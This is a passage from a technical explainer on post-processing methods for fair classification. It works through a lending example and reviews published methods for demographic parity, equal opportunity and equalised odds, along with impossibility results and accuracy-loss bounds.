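3. For each possible number of acceptances in the disadvantaged group, find the largest number in the advantaged group that is still on or below the frontier.
4. Look up the running totals for that pair of numbers and add them together.
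5. Choose the pair with the lowest total, and make the flips that lead to it.

The sorting takes most of the computing time, so the method is fast even for large groups. With a target of exact parity, it would consider these options for the example:

| Promotions in B | Twenty applicants: demotions in A | Total accepted | Correct predictions lost | Forty applicants: demotions in A | Total accepted | Correct predictions lost |
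|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.60 | 12 | 8 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 9 | 12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | **0.70** | 6 | 16 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.72 | 3 | 20 | **0.92** |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 1.02 | 0 | 24 | 1.02 |

Greedy swapping stops at two promotions in both cases. Optimal swapping also compares the next row, which is better for the forty applicants. Implementations should include the row with no promotions. The paper's text starts at zero promotions, but its formula starts at one.

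The frontier in the paper is a disparate impact ratio of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. In symbols, with a for the number accepted from A and b for the number accepted from B:

a ≤ (n_A / n_B) × b / (1 − ε), rounded down

A gap in points works just as well. Only the line on the grid changes.

The cost in step 1 looks more complicated in the paper than it is here. The classifier gives each person a pair of probabilities, p for acceptance and 1 − p for rejection, and a decision corresponds to the pair (1, 0) or (0, 1). The loss measures the distance between the two pairs. It can be the sum of absolute differences (the L1 norm), the sum of squared differences (the L2 norm) or a weighted mixture. The cost of a flip is the resulting increase in the loss. For a demotion:

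L1: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 2(2p − 1)

L2: 2p² − 2(1 − p)² = 2(2p − 1)

The two costs are identical, and both are twice the flip cost. Promotions likewise give 2(1 − 2p). With two classes, therefore, neither the choice of norm nor the weight in the mixture affects which flips are best. The choice of norm matters only with three or more classes.

### When the number of acceptances has a limit

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, point out that most post-processing methods set no upper limit on positive predictions, although hospitals have a fixed number of beds and employers can interview only so many people. On the grid, a limit is a diagonal line, and Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues discard every option above it. For the forty applicants, a limit of 20 changes nothing. With a limit of 16, the best remaining option is two promotions and six demotions, which raises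 the loss from 0.92 to 1.50.

Discarding candidates in this way can miss the best answer. Suppose the lender with twenty applicants wants a ratio of at least 0.8 and can make only eight loans. With four acceptances from B, the frontier allows five from A, which makes nine loans, so the procedure discards that candidate. It then chooses three from each group, at a loss of 1.00. But four from each group also meets both conditions and loses only 0.70. Applying the limit in step 3 fixes this. For each number of acceptances in B, the procedure then takes the largest number in A that satisfies both the frontier and the limit.

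A limit on the number of loans can also change who is flipped. In the altered example, where three people in A scored 0.75, the best correction without a limit was four promotions, which raised the number of loans from eight to twelve. If the lender can still make only eight loans, the best correction is to promote two people in B and demote two of the people who scored 0.75. Compared with the unlimited correction, the applicants in B who scored 0.34 and 0.30 and two good candidates in A go without loans.

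Once all the places are taken, the threshold of 0.5 no longer matters, because every promotion requires a demotion. Swapping a person in A with score p_A for a person in B with score p_B loses an expected 2(p_A − p_B) correct predictions. Half of this is the expected number of true positives lost, such as borrowers who would have repaid. The table shows this number for the twenty applicants when selection rates are equalised, compared with giving the same number of loans to the highest scorers.

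| Loans available | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected repayers lost | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The loss is small when loans are very scarce or very plentiful, and largest when there are eight, the number of applicants the uncorrected classifier accepts. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) reports the same bell shape in its experiments and explains it with a bound. The number of swaps can't exceed the number of people accepted, the number rejected or the size of the smaller group, so if any of these is small, the loss must be small too. Each swap changes two predictions, so accuracy can fall by at most twice the share of people demoted, although the paper gives the limit as that share alone.

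The pattern is less regular for precision, the share of accepted people who are truly positive. Goethals and colleagues measured the precision lost by equalising selection rates on six datasets, at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. The loss was highest at low rates on four datasets, at medium rates on one and at high rates on one. Averaged over all rates, it ranged from 0.1 points on a set of skin images to 6.9 points on CelebA. It was 2.5 points on Adult and 2.6 on COMPAS. Losing one good borrower lowers precision more when there are fewer loans, which helps to explain the peaks at low rates.

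Accuracy and precision treat all correct decisions as equally valuable, but much more is at stake when some people would benefit far more than others from a scarce place. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) reports that the utility lost by enforcing fairness definitions, rather than maximising utility, can be unbounded. It also proposes an adapted form of proportional fairness and a variant of equal opportunity with bounded utility loss.

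Singh and colleagues instead use one threshold for everyone, because they regard group thresholds as unlawful in US employment and credit decisions. They calculate the threshold that best balances missed cases, false alarms and the gap in true positive rates, and raise it if it would select more people than capacity allows. In over 80% of the configurations they tested, the capacity limit alone determined the threshold, so the weight given to fairness had no effect. For the twenty applicants, a single threshold equalises selection rates only if it rejects everyone or is set at 0.15 or below, where it accepts at least nine people from each group.

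### How the procedures compared in the 2025 experiment

Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues tested the procedures on five standard datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing (predicting whether a bank's customers will take up a deposit) and Law School (predicting who passes the bar exam). They trained five kinds of classifier (logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, bagging and boosting) and used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn. They set the tolerance to zero throughout. Each entry below gives the accuracy and then the remaining demographic parity gap in points, averaged over the 25 combinations of classifier and fold. The entries for optimal swapping are for the L1 version.

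| Dataset | Optimal swapping | Greedy swapping | Massaging | Reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.7%, 0.0 | 84.6%, 0.0 | 84.6%, 0.0 | 85.2%, 6.8 |
| Bank Marketing | 90.0%, 0.0 | 89.6%, 0.1 | 90.0%, 0.1 | 90.2%, 13.7 |
| COMPAS | 66.3%, 0.0 | 66.4%, 0.1 | 66.3%, 0.2 | 67.8%, 23.4 |
| German Credit | 73.2%, 1.4 | 72.8%, 1.6 | 72.9%, 1.9 | 73.6%, 8.7 |
| Law School | 94.9%, 0.0 | 94.7%, 0.0 | 94.7%, 0.1 | 95.1%, 4.5 |

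Optimal swapping, greedy swapping and massaging all came close to parity, and their accuracies differed by less than 0.4 points on every dataset. The paper also reports L2 and mixed versions of optimal swapping, which should make flips as good as the L1 version's when there are only two classes. Their accuracies still differ from the L1 version's by up to 0.1 points, so a difference of that size between two methods is no evidence that one is better. Ties between people with equal scores are a likely cause of this variation.

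The reject option was the most accurate method on all five datasets, but it left much larger gaps in selection rates. The researchers found that in some cases it had flipped too many predictions and reversed the original disparity. They suggest that the tolerance of zero was too restrictive for this method.

As θ grows towards 0.5, the reject option ends up rejecting everyone in A and accepting everyone in B, so the gap must cross zero at some point. With large groups and finely graded scores, some width will bring it very close to zero. The 23.4-point gap that remained on COMPAS is therefore due more to how the width was chosen, or to tied scores, than to the limits of a symmetric band. Optimal swapping also had the advantage of choosing its flips on the same people it was tested on, which is possible because selection rates don't depend on true labels.

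The table has no row for the uncorrected classifiers, so it can't show how much accuracy any of the methods lost. The 84.7% on Adult could be half a point below the starting accuracy or several points below it. The table also can't show whether the reject option would be more or less accurate than optimal swapping at the same gap. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) say researchers in the field commonly make the mistake of comparing methods that meet the fairness target to different degrees and then crediting one of them with a better trade-off. They recommend comparing methods at the same remaining gap and reporting the accuracy of the unconstrained model behind each.

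The paper's ranking rests instead on a combined score, F1DP, which several of the same researchers proposed in 2024:

F1DP = 2 × accuracy × (1 − gap) / (accuracy + 1 − gap)

Optimal swapping had the highest F1DP on every dataset, and its lead was statistically significant in tests on 125 comparisons. However, this result depends on how F1DP weighs accuracy against fairness. At an accuracy of 85% and a gap near zero, closing one more point of the gap raises the score as much as gaining 0.72 points of accuracy. Among the twenty applicants, closing the last point of the gap lowers accuracy by only about 0.15 points, so the score would keep rising all the way to parity. F1DP therefore tends to favour whichever method gets closest to a zero gap, and a lender that cares less about the last few points would rank the methods differently. The 125 comparisons also come from just five datasets, with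 five classifiers tested on the same people, so they are far from independent.

In the experiment, optimal swapping reliably hit its target. The case for its accuracy rests more on arithmetic than on the experiment. If the scores are calibrated and there is no limit on acceptances, no other set of flips that meets the same target has a lower expected loss. In practice, massaging may do almost as well, and it is simpler to explain.

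### Choosing the settings

Anyone using one of these procedures has to decide how large a gap to tolerate, whether to allow demotions, and whether the number of acceptances can change. The table gives the best flips under several combinations of these choices. The uncorrected classifier accepts 8 of the 20 applicants in one group and 20 of the 40 in the other.

| Target | Flips allowed | Twenty applicants: flips | Accuracy points lost | Accepted | Forty applicants: flips | Accuracy points lost | Accepted |
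|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Both directions | 2 promotions, 2 demotions | 3.5 | 8 | 3 promotions, 3 demotions | 2.3 | 20 |
| Parity | Promotions only | 4 promotions | 5.1 | 12 | 4 promotions | 2.6 | 24 |
| Ratio of 0.8 | Both directions | 2 promotions, 1 demotion | 2.0 | 9 | 2 promotions, 3 demotions | 1.5 | 19 |
| Ratio of 0.8 | Promotions only | 3 promotions | 3.1 | 11 | 3 promotions | 1.6 | 23 |

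The tolerance has a large effect on accuracy. Aiming for a ratio of 0.8 instead of parity reduces the accuracy loss by 1.5 points for the twenty applicants and by 0.8 points for the forty. It is better to compare several tolerances than to pick one in advance, and optimal swapping makes this easy because it can list the accuracy loss at every end point along each frontier.

Allowing only promotions means that nobody loses a loan that the classifier would have given them. How much more accuracy this loses than flipping in both directions depends on the size of the disadvantaged group. The difference is substantial when the groups are equal in size. When B is a quarter of the applicants, meeting the 0.8 ratio with promotions alone loses only about 0.05 points more, and three people in A keep loans they would otherwise have lost.

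Reaching parity without demotions, though, takes as many new places as the gap multiplied by the size of the disadvantaged group, which is four in both versions of the example. These are also the lender's riskiest loans, with an average repayment probability of 37%. If the lender can't fund them, it can't reach parity through promotions alone, and Goethals and colleagues argue that taking places from the better-off group is then often necessary. They add that leaving places empty to achieve equality would be levelling down, which means closing a gap by making one group worse off and no one better off. A lender with a fixed budget should therefore check whether its correction uses all the available loans. For the forty applicants, the most accurate way to meet the 0.8 ratio accepts 19 people, one fewer than before. The twentieth loan can't go to the next person in A, because that would lower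 the ratio to 0.75, but it can go to the applicant in B with a score of 0.34, which raises the ratio to 1 and the loss of accuracy to 2.3 points.

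## Flipping predictions to equalise error rates

A lender can equalise selection rates without knowing who repaid, but to meet equal opportunity or equalised odds it needs past cases with known outcomes. In the method Hardt and colleagues describe, the lender uses these cases to work out a rule, then applies it to new applicants knowing only their group and the model's output. For two groups and a yes-or-no classifier, the lender can work out the rule from eight counts, one for each combination of group, true outcome and prediction. Someone else could therefore do the calculation without seeing individual records.

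The counts have to be large enough to estimate each group's error rates reliably. If a classifier accepted 60 of the 100 good borrowers on record in one group, the group's underlying true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Hardt and colleagues treat the rates as known.

### Equal opportunity for the twenty applicants

Calibrated scores can replace missing labels when estimating true positive rates. Promoting someone in group B with a score of p adds p expected repayers to those accepted. B has 3.89 expected repayers, so its estimated true positive rate rises by p/3.89. Demoting someone in A lowers A's rate by p/5.65. Within a group, flipping someone with a higher score therefore changes the gap in true positive rates more, whereas every flip changes the demographic parity gap by the same amount.

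| Flip | Flip cost | Gap closed | Accuracy points lost per point of gap | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 38.6 points |
| Promote B 0.45 | 0.10 | 11.6 points | 0.043 | 27.0 points |
| Demote A 0.55 | 0.10 | 9.7 points | 0.051 | 17.3 points |
| Promote B 0.40 | 0.20 | 10.3 points | 0.097 | 7.0 points |
| Demote A 0.65 | 0.30 | 11.5 points | 0.130 | −4.5 points |

The fourth flip overshoots, so the lender can make it with probability 0.61 to get an expected gap of zero. This brings the expected total loss to 0.58 correct predictions, or 2.9 points of accuracy. With thousands of applicants, the lender wouldn't need to randomise. Hardt and colleagues show that one fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity when scores vary continuously.

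This correction leaves an expected false positive rate of 15.8% in A and 23.7% in B, so it doesn't achieve equalised odds. Fixed thresholds usually can't match both error rates between the groups at once.

### Flipping labels at random

Some organisations get only a yes or a no from their model, with no score. For this case Hardt and colleagues use four flip probabilities, two for each group:

- q₁ is the probability that a positive prediction stays positive.
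- q₀ is the probability that a negative prediction becomes positive.

A group's new error rates follow directly:

new TPR = q₁ × TPR + q₀ × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = q₁ × FPR + q₀ × (1 − FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Each choice of q₁ and q₀ gives a new pair of rates, which we can plot as a point with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The attainable points fill a four-sided region whose corners correspond to keeping every prediction, rejecting everyone, accepting everyone and reversing every prediction.

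Equalised odds holds when both groups end up at the same point, so that point has to lie in both regions. The best one has the fewest expected errors, which for each group are:

expected errors = positives × (1 − new TPR) + negatives × new FPR

The errors and the constraints are linear in the four probabilities, so finding the best probabilities is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly and exactly.

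Suppose each group has 100 truly positive and 100 truly negative people. The classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in group A, and rates of 0.6 and 0.2 in group B. B's region lies entirely inside A's. Random flips can't lift B to A's point, because they can't tell the 40 good borrowers whom the classifier wrongly rejected in B from the 80 people it rightly rejected. The common point therefore has to come from B's region, and B's own point is the best there. For group A, this means solving two equations:

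0.8 q₁ + 0.2 q₀ = 0.6

0.2 q₁ + 0.8 q₀ = 0.2

The solution is q₁ = 0.733 and q₀ = 0.067. On average, the correction randomly flips about 27 of A's 100 positive predictions to negative and about 7 of its 100 negative predictions to positive, or about 33 of its 200 predictions in total.

| Group A | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Truly positive, rejected | 20 | 40 |
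| Truly negative, accepted | 20 | 20 |
| Truly negative, rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |

B keeps its predictions and its accuracy of 70%, so the correction is pure levelling down, and accuracy across both groups falls from 75% to 70%. The rows for A's truly negative people don't change, even though about five people whom the classifier had wrongly accepted are now rejected and about five whom it had rightly rejected are now accepted.

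Equal opportunity would reduce accuracy less here. The way to reach it that loses the least accuracy is to flip a random quarter of A's positive predictions to negative, which lowers A's true positive rate to 0.6 and its false positive rate to 0.15. Overall accuracy falls to 71.25%, and again nobody in B gains.

### Using scores instead of bare labels

Random flips treat a confident acceptance and a marginal one alike. With scores, the lender can better choose which predictions to flip, and the ROC curve shows how much this helps. The curve plots a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, so each threshold is one point. Choosing at random between two thresholds can give any point on the straight line between their points. Together, these points fill the curve's convex hull, the smallest region with no dents that contains the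 curve. This region is never smaller than the one for labels alone and is usually larger.

At each false positive rate, the best point that both groups can reach lies on the lower outline. The lender has to give up some accuracy in the group with the higher outline. Hardt and colleagues do this with two thresholds. The lender accepts everyone above the upper threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one and accepts those in between with a fixed probability.

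The table compares the corrections for the twenty applicants, with all rates expected.

| Correction | TPR in A and B | FPR in A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3%, 43.7% | 31.0%, 4.9% | 75.8% |
| Equal opportunity, using scores | 65.6%, 65.6% | 15.8%, 23.7% | 72.9% |
| Demographic parity, using scores | 61.1%, 65.6% | 12.6%, 23.7% | 72.3% |
| Equalised odds, using scores | 55.3%, 55.3% | 13.9%, 13.9% | 71.4% |
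| Equalised odds, using bare labels | 52.5%, 52.5% | 19.8%, 19.8% | 67.0% |

If the lender has only the accept/reject labels, it keeps each acceptance in A with probability 0.64 and accepts each rejected person in B with probability 0.16. This loses 8.8 points of accuracy. With scores, meeting equalised odds loses 4.4 points, because the lender can choose to accept only the rejected B applicant with a score of 0.45.

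Most of the remaining loss is in group A. If the lender accepted A's four highest scorers, A's true positive rate would be 61.1% and its false positive rate would be 12.6%. Both are better than the common rates, so the lender has to make its decisions about A worse on purpose. One way is to ignore the scores of a random 15% of A and offer each of those people a loan with probability 0.21.

The coin toss is unnecessary when the two groups' ROC curves coincide, even if each group needs a different threshold to reach the same point on the curve. This would happen if the model worked equally well for both groups but added a fixed amount to everyone's score in one of them. Using a different fixed threshold for each group would then undo the shift.

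Hardt and colleagues measured the lost profit on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers. They assumed that a lender profits from a loan only if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Compared with the most profitable thresholds, equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the profit, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds lost more than equal opportunity because it gives up the score's better accuracy for white borrowers. It also made it slightly harder for good borrowers in every group to get a loan.

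Among the twenty applicants, meeting demographic parity loses less accuracy than meeting equalised odds, whereas in the credit data it loses more. Which target loses more depends on the base rates and on how well the scores predict outcomes in each group, so a lender has to calculate both losses on its own data.

### Two bias scores for equalised odds

For demographic parity and equal opportunity, a single bias score puts everyone in a fixed order, and a stricter tolerance only moves the cut-off further down the list. For equalised odds, Chen and colleagues give each person two bias scores, one for each true label y:

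s_y(X) = (2Ŷ − 1) / η(X) × [P(group A, Y = y | X) / P(group A, Y = y) − P(group B, Y = y | X) / P(group B, Y = y)], for y = 0 and y = 1

Here η is the flip cost, as before. The score s₁ is the amount by which a flip narrows the gap in true positive rates per unit of accuracy lost, and s₀ is the same quantity for false positive rates. The best rule flips a prediction when

z₀ s₀ + z₁ s₁ > 1

where the weights z₀ and z₁ depend on the tolerance. If we plot each person as a point with coordinates s₀ and s₁, the rule is a straight line with the flipped people on one side.

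A stricter tolerance can rotate this line as well as shift it. Chen and colleagues tried the rule on 1,200 artificial data points and found that it flipped some predictions at a tolerance of 0.15 but not at 0.01. They conclude that no single score can rank people by how fair the decisions about them are when the target is equalised odds.

The same thing happens to the B applicant with a score of 0.40. At a tolerance of about 7 points, the best correction is the first three flips in the equal opportunity table, including this person's promotion. The true positive rates are then 7.0 points apart and the false positive rates 3.0 points apart. At a tolerance of zero, the lender rejects this person again, because both groups must have whatever rates B reaches, and giving both groups the rates that result from this promotion would add 1.03 expected false positives for 0.98 true positives. A lender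 that tightened its tolerance in stages would first offer this person a loan and later refuse it, although nothing about the person had changed.

Another complication arises when the lender knows everyone's group. Everyone in A then satisfies the same equation:

P(group A, Y = 1) × s₁ − P(group A, Y = 0) × s₀ = 1

All of A's points therefore lie on one straight line, and the best cut-off line can coincide with it, as it does for the twenty applicants at a tolerance of zero. The rule then can't determine whom to flip in A, so the lender has to use random mixing. Chen and colleagues' theorem rules out such ties by assuming that the two scores vary continuously together.

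To fit the rule, they train a model to predict group and label together, then draw a line through each pair of points from a sample of labelled validation cases. They keep the most accurate line that meets the tolerance. For Adult, they used 3,000 points, which gives about 4.5 million lines to check. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, object that the search time grows exponentially with the number of fairness constraints. Their own method handles more than two classes and finds the weights by linear programming, which remains manageable with many constraints.

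Chen and colleagues compared their rule with that of Hardt and colleagues on six tasks from CelebA. With the tolerance set to 1 point, their rule lost between 0.9 and 5.1 points of accuracy and left gaps of 1.7 to 4.0 points. The older method lost between 3.9 and 10.6 points and left gaps of 0.5 to 3.8. The gaps are similar enough for a fair comparison, but the result is weak evidence of how well group thresholds can perform at their best. The older method used each person's actual group, while the newer one estimated it. With good scores and well-fitted thresholds, using the actual group should be an advantage, so the comparison probably used bare labels or poorly fitted scores.

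Both approaches need enough labelled data. The newer rule did relatively poorly on COMPAS, which its designers attribute to unreliable estimates from a dataset of only 5,278 people.

### Why the targets conflict

Equal error rates do not make positive predictions equally reliable in both groups. After the score-based equalised odds correction, 84% of the loans to group A would be repaid, compared with 72% of the loans to group B. These shares are the groups' precision, so the correction does not satisfy predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups.

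Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two goals clash. In a group with base rate b, the true positives make up b × TPR of the group and the false positives (1 − b) × FPR. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives:

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

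If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The only exceptions are classifiers that produce no false positives or no true positives.

The formula explains a dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that its predictions were equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants and found recidivism rates of 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. If precision were 65% and the true positive rate 60% in both groups, the false positive rate would be 34% for black defendants and 21% for white defendants. Both sides' findings could therefore be true, and no choice of flips could have equalised all three measures.

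Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for truly positive people in both groups, and the same average score for truly negative people in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The reasoning is short:

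1. Let x be the average score of truly positive people and y the average score of truly negative people, the same in both groups.
2. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate b, so b = b × x + (1 − b) × y.
3. Rearranging gives y = (1 − x) × b / (1 − b).
4. If b differs between groups, one pair of values for x and y can satisfy this equation in both only if x = 1 and y = 0. Every positive person then scores 1 and every negative person scores 0.

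Allowing small gaps helps only a little, since Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. A group with base rate b has a selection rate of b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR, so if two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. With unequal base rates, this difference is zero only if TPR equals FPR, so that good and bad borrowers have the same chance of a loan. Xian and Zhao note that requiring both exact demographic parity and exact equalised odds generally leaves only classifiers that give everyone the same prediction.

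All these results treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, ask what happens if people change their behaviour in response to the consequences of a decision, such as the size of a fine. In their model, an institution first equalises error rates by random post-processing and then adjusts the consequences for each group until the base rates match. Error rates and precision can then both be equal across groups. But people in different groups may face different consequences for the same decision. The method also works only if the institution can change how people behave, which a lender may be unable to do for borrowers who default because they lose a job.

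### Keeping several gaps small at once

Exact equality on every measure is impossible, so a practical method has to allow some tolerance. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, keep several gaps within a tolerance at the same time. They choose the error rates for each group before choosing anyone to flip:

1. Plot each group's ROC curve on labelled data and take its convex hull.
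2. Find the pair of error rates for each group, on or under its hull, that loses the least accuracy while keeping every gap within its tolerance.
3. Choose group thresholds, randomly mixed where necessary, as a starting rule.
4. Add further randomness until each group reaches its target rates.

Linear programming solves the second step for demographic parity and equalised odds. Predictive parity is harder because precision is a ratio of two quantities that both change with the error rates. The constraint becomes linear if we fix a central value that each group's precision has to stay near. The method tries 1,000 central values, solves a linear programme for each and keeps the best solution. If no rates meet the tolerances, it loosens them all by the smallest common factor that works.

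For the last step, Jiang and Dobriban offer two procedures that reach the same rates. One replaces the model's predictions for a random share of a group, accepting those people with a fixed probability, as in the correction for group A above. The other flips positive and negative predictions with separate probabilities, like the four-number method of Hardt and colleagues.

They tested the method with a small neural network and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. In the main experiments, they allowed a gap of up to 0.05 between groups in each of selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision. They also calculated an "oracle", the best result available to someone who could see the test labels when choosing the target rates.

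| Data | Gaps limited | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, two racial groups | Four, to 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ACSIncome, men and women | Four, to 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ACSIncome, five racial groups | Four, to 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ACSIncome, five racial groups | Three, including false omission rates, to 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

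The oracle lost almost as much accuracy as the method, so estimating the target rates better would recover little. Most of the loss comes from imposing these targets on this model's scores. A model with better scores could have higher ROC curves and might lose less, but the comparison with the oracle doesn't test this because the oracle uses the same model.

The method did not always meet its targets exactly. The average precision gap on the test data was 0.07 for COMPAS and for the five racial groups in ACSIncome. Jiang and Dobriban count a target as met if the result is within two standard deviations of it, a generous standard when results vary this much between splits.

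Much of the accuracy loss comes from combining the targets. When Jiang and Dobriban applied Xian and Zhao's method with demographic parity as the only target, accuracy fell by only about one point on COMPAS and on the five-group version of ACSIncome. But the precision gap, which selection rates alone don't show, widened from 0.07 to 0.15 on COMPAS and from 0.23 to 0.35 on ACSIncome.

The last row of the table replaces selection rates and false positive rates with false omission rates. A group's false omission rate is the share of its rejected people who are truly positive, such as rejected applicants who would have repaid. Even with a looser tolerance of 0.10, accuracy fell by about 21 points. The correction also doubled the gap in selection rates from 0.24 to 0.48 and widened the gap in false positive rates from 0.09 to 0.57, since neither was among the three targets. The accuracy loss also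 depends on the number and make-up of the groups, as the same three targets lowered accuracy by only 3 points on COMPAS.

Jiang and Dobriban report that their main experiments needed few "interventions", about 6% of predictions on COMPAS and 3% on the five-group version of ACSIncome. These figures count changes from the starting rule in step 3, whose group thresholds are already adjusted. They leave out the changes that rule makes to the original classifier's predictions, so they are not the share of people whose predictions changed. If a group's target rates lie exactly on its hull, the count for that group is zero, however far its threshold has moved.

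The reported intervention rates understate how many predictions changed, because flipping 3% of predictions cannot lower accuracy by 10 points. On the five-group ACSIncome data, at least 10% of predictions must have changed. In the experiment with false omission rates, at least 21% must have changed, although the reported intervention rate was about 6%. To find out how many people a correction affects, a lender should compare each person's final prediction with the base classifier's.

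## Why accuracy usually falls, and when it does not

If the scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.5, the base classifier already predicts the more likely outcome for each person, so flipping a prediction lowers expected accuracy unless the score is exactly 0.5. Choosing carefully which predictions to flip can reduce the loss but not remove it.

This argument holds only if the scores match the real frequencies in each group, the threshold suits the goal, the labels record what the decision-maker cares about, and the lender can accept as many people as it likes. If any of these conditions fails, a flip can reduce accuracy by less than the formula predicts, or even raise it.

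### How much a correction has to lose

A perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of d, the difference between the groups' base rates. The best plan for closing it flips people in the smaller group only, as Kamiran and Calders showed, so the loss is:

accuracy lost by a perfect classifier at parity = d × the smaller group's share of the population

In a large population with the same base rates as the twenty applicants, d is 17.6 points. Accuracy falls by 8.8 points if the groups are equal in size and by 4.4 points if B is a quarter of the population. In both cases all the errors fall on B, whose error rate rises from zero to 17.6%.

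Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a related limit for any classifier, perfect or not:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ d − demographic parity gap

At parity the proof takes three steps:

1. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only through mistakes, so its error rate is at least the distance between the two rates.
2. At parity both groups have the same selection rate, s. Their error rates are at least the distances from s to each base rate.
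3. Wherever s lies, those two distances add up to at least d.

At least one group therefore has an error rate of d/2 or more. Overall error is the average of the two groups' error rates, weighted by group size, so it can't be less than d times the smaller group's share. No classifier at parity can be more accurate than a perfect classifier after the fewest flips needed to reach parity.

The bound sets a minimum for the errors that remain at parity, not for the accuracy lost in reaching it. The uncorrected classifier for the twenty applicants has expected error rates of 23.5% in A and 24.9% in B. These already add up to far more than 17.6 points, so the bound alone doesn't show that reaching parity must reduce accuracy. The same is true of Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult data, where d is 19.7 points and 67% of the people are men. They trained a neural network alongside an adversary,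 a second network that learns to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features, and gave the adversary more and more weight.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

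The bound allows an overall error as low as 6.4% at parity, so it explains little of the accuracy loss in this table. On the best possible trade-off curve, closing one more point of gap never loses more accuracy than the larger group's share, which is 0.67 points here. In the last row, raising the weight from 5 to 50 lost 3.5 points of accuracy and closed only 0.4 points of gap. A better method would have avoided most of that loss.

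Equalised odds doesn't in itself require a loss of accuracy, because a perfect classifier satisfies it without any flips, whatever the base rates. When correcting for equalised odds lowers accuracy, as it does for the twenty applicants, this is because the scores are imperfect. Better scores can eventually remove that loss, but not the loss that demographic parity imposes when base rates differ.

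### Why better scores make flips dearer

Suppose 100 applicants have a score of 0.40, and new data shows that 50 of them have a probability of 0.20 and the other 50 a probability of 0.60. Before the new data, flipping any one of the 100 predictions lost 0.20 correct predictions on average. Now a flip loses 0.60 for half of the applicants and 0.20 for the other half, an average of 0.40. Splitting a score this way never lowers the average loss per flip, and raises it whenever some of the new scores fall on the other side of 0.5.

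Extra data still can't lower the best accuracy a lender can reach at parity, because the lender could ignore the data and make the same decisions as before. The table compares the current scores with perfect information, for a large population with the same mix of scores as the twenty applicants.

| | Accuracy before correction | Best accuracy at parity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current scores | 75.8% | 72.3% | 3.5 points |
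| Perfect information | 100% | 91.2% | 8.8 points |

A lender that picked the model with the smaller loss would pick the worse model.

### Scores that are wrong for one group

Suppose the scores of B's eight rejected applicants are all 0.15 too low. The applicants with scores of 0.45 and 0.40 then have true probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, so promoting them gains 0.30 correct predictions. The two demotions still lose 0.40, so the usual four flips lose 0.10 in total instead of 0.70.

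The lender can do better by correcting the scores first. The corrected scores qualify those two applicants for acceptance, which adds 0.30 expected correct predictions and cuts the gap to 20 points. To close the rest, the lender accepts one rejected applicant with a corrected score of 0.49 and makes one more flip that loses 0.10, for a total loss of 0.12. It reaches parity with 0.18 more expected correct predictions than it started with.

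All of that gain comes from correcting the scores, since the parity target still lowered accuracy once they were correct. If B's scores were instead too high, the promotions would lower accuracy by more than the formula predicts.

### A threshold nobody tuned

Flipping predictions to reach parity can also raise accuracy when the threshold is badly placed. Suppose the lender accepts everyone with a score of 0.25 or more. It makes eight loans in A and seven in B, with an expected accuracy of 65.2%. Rejecting the A applicant with a score of 0.30 brings the groups to parity and raises expected accuracy to 67.2%.

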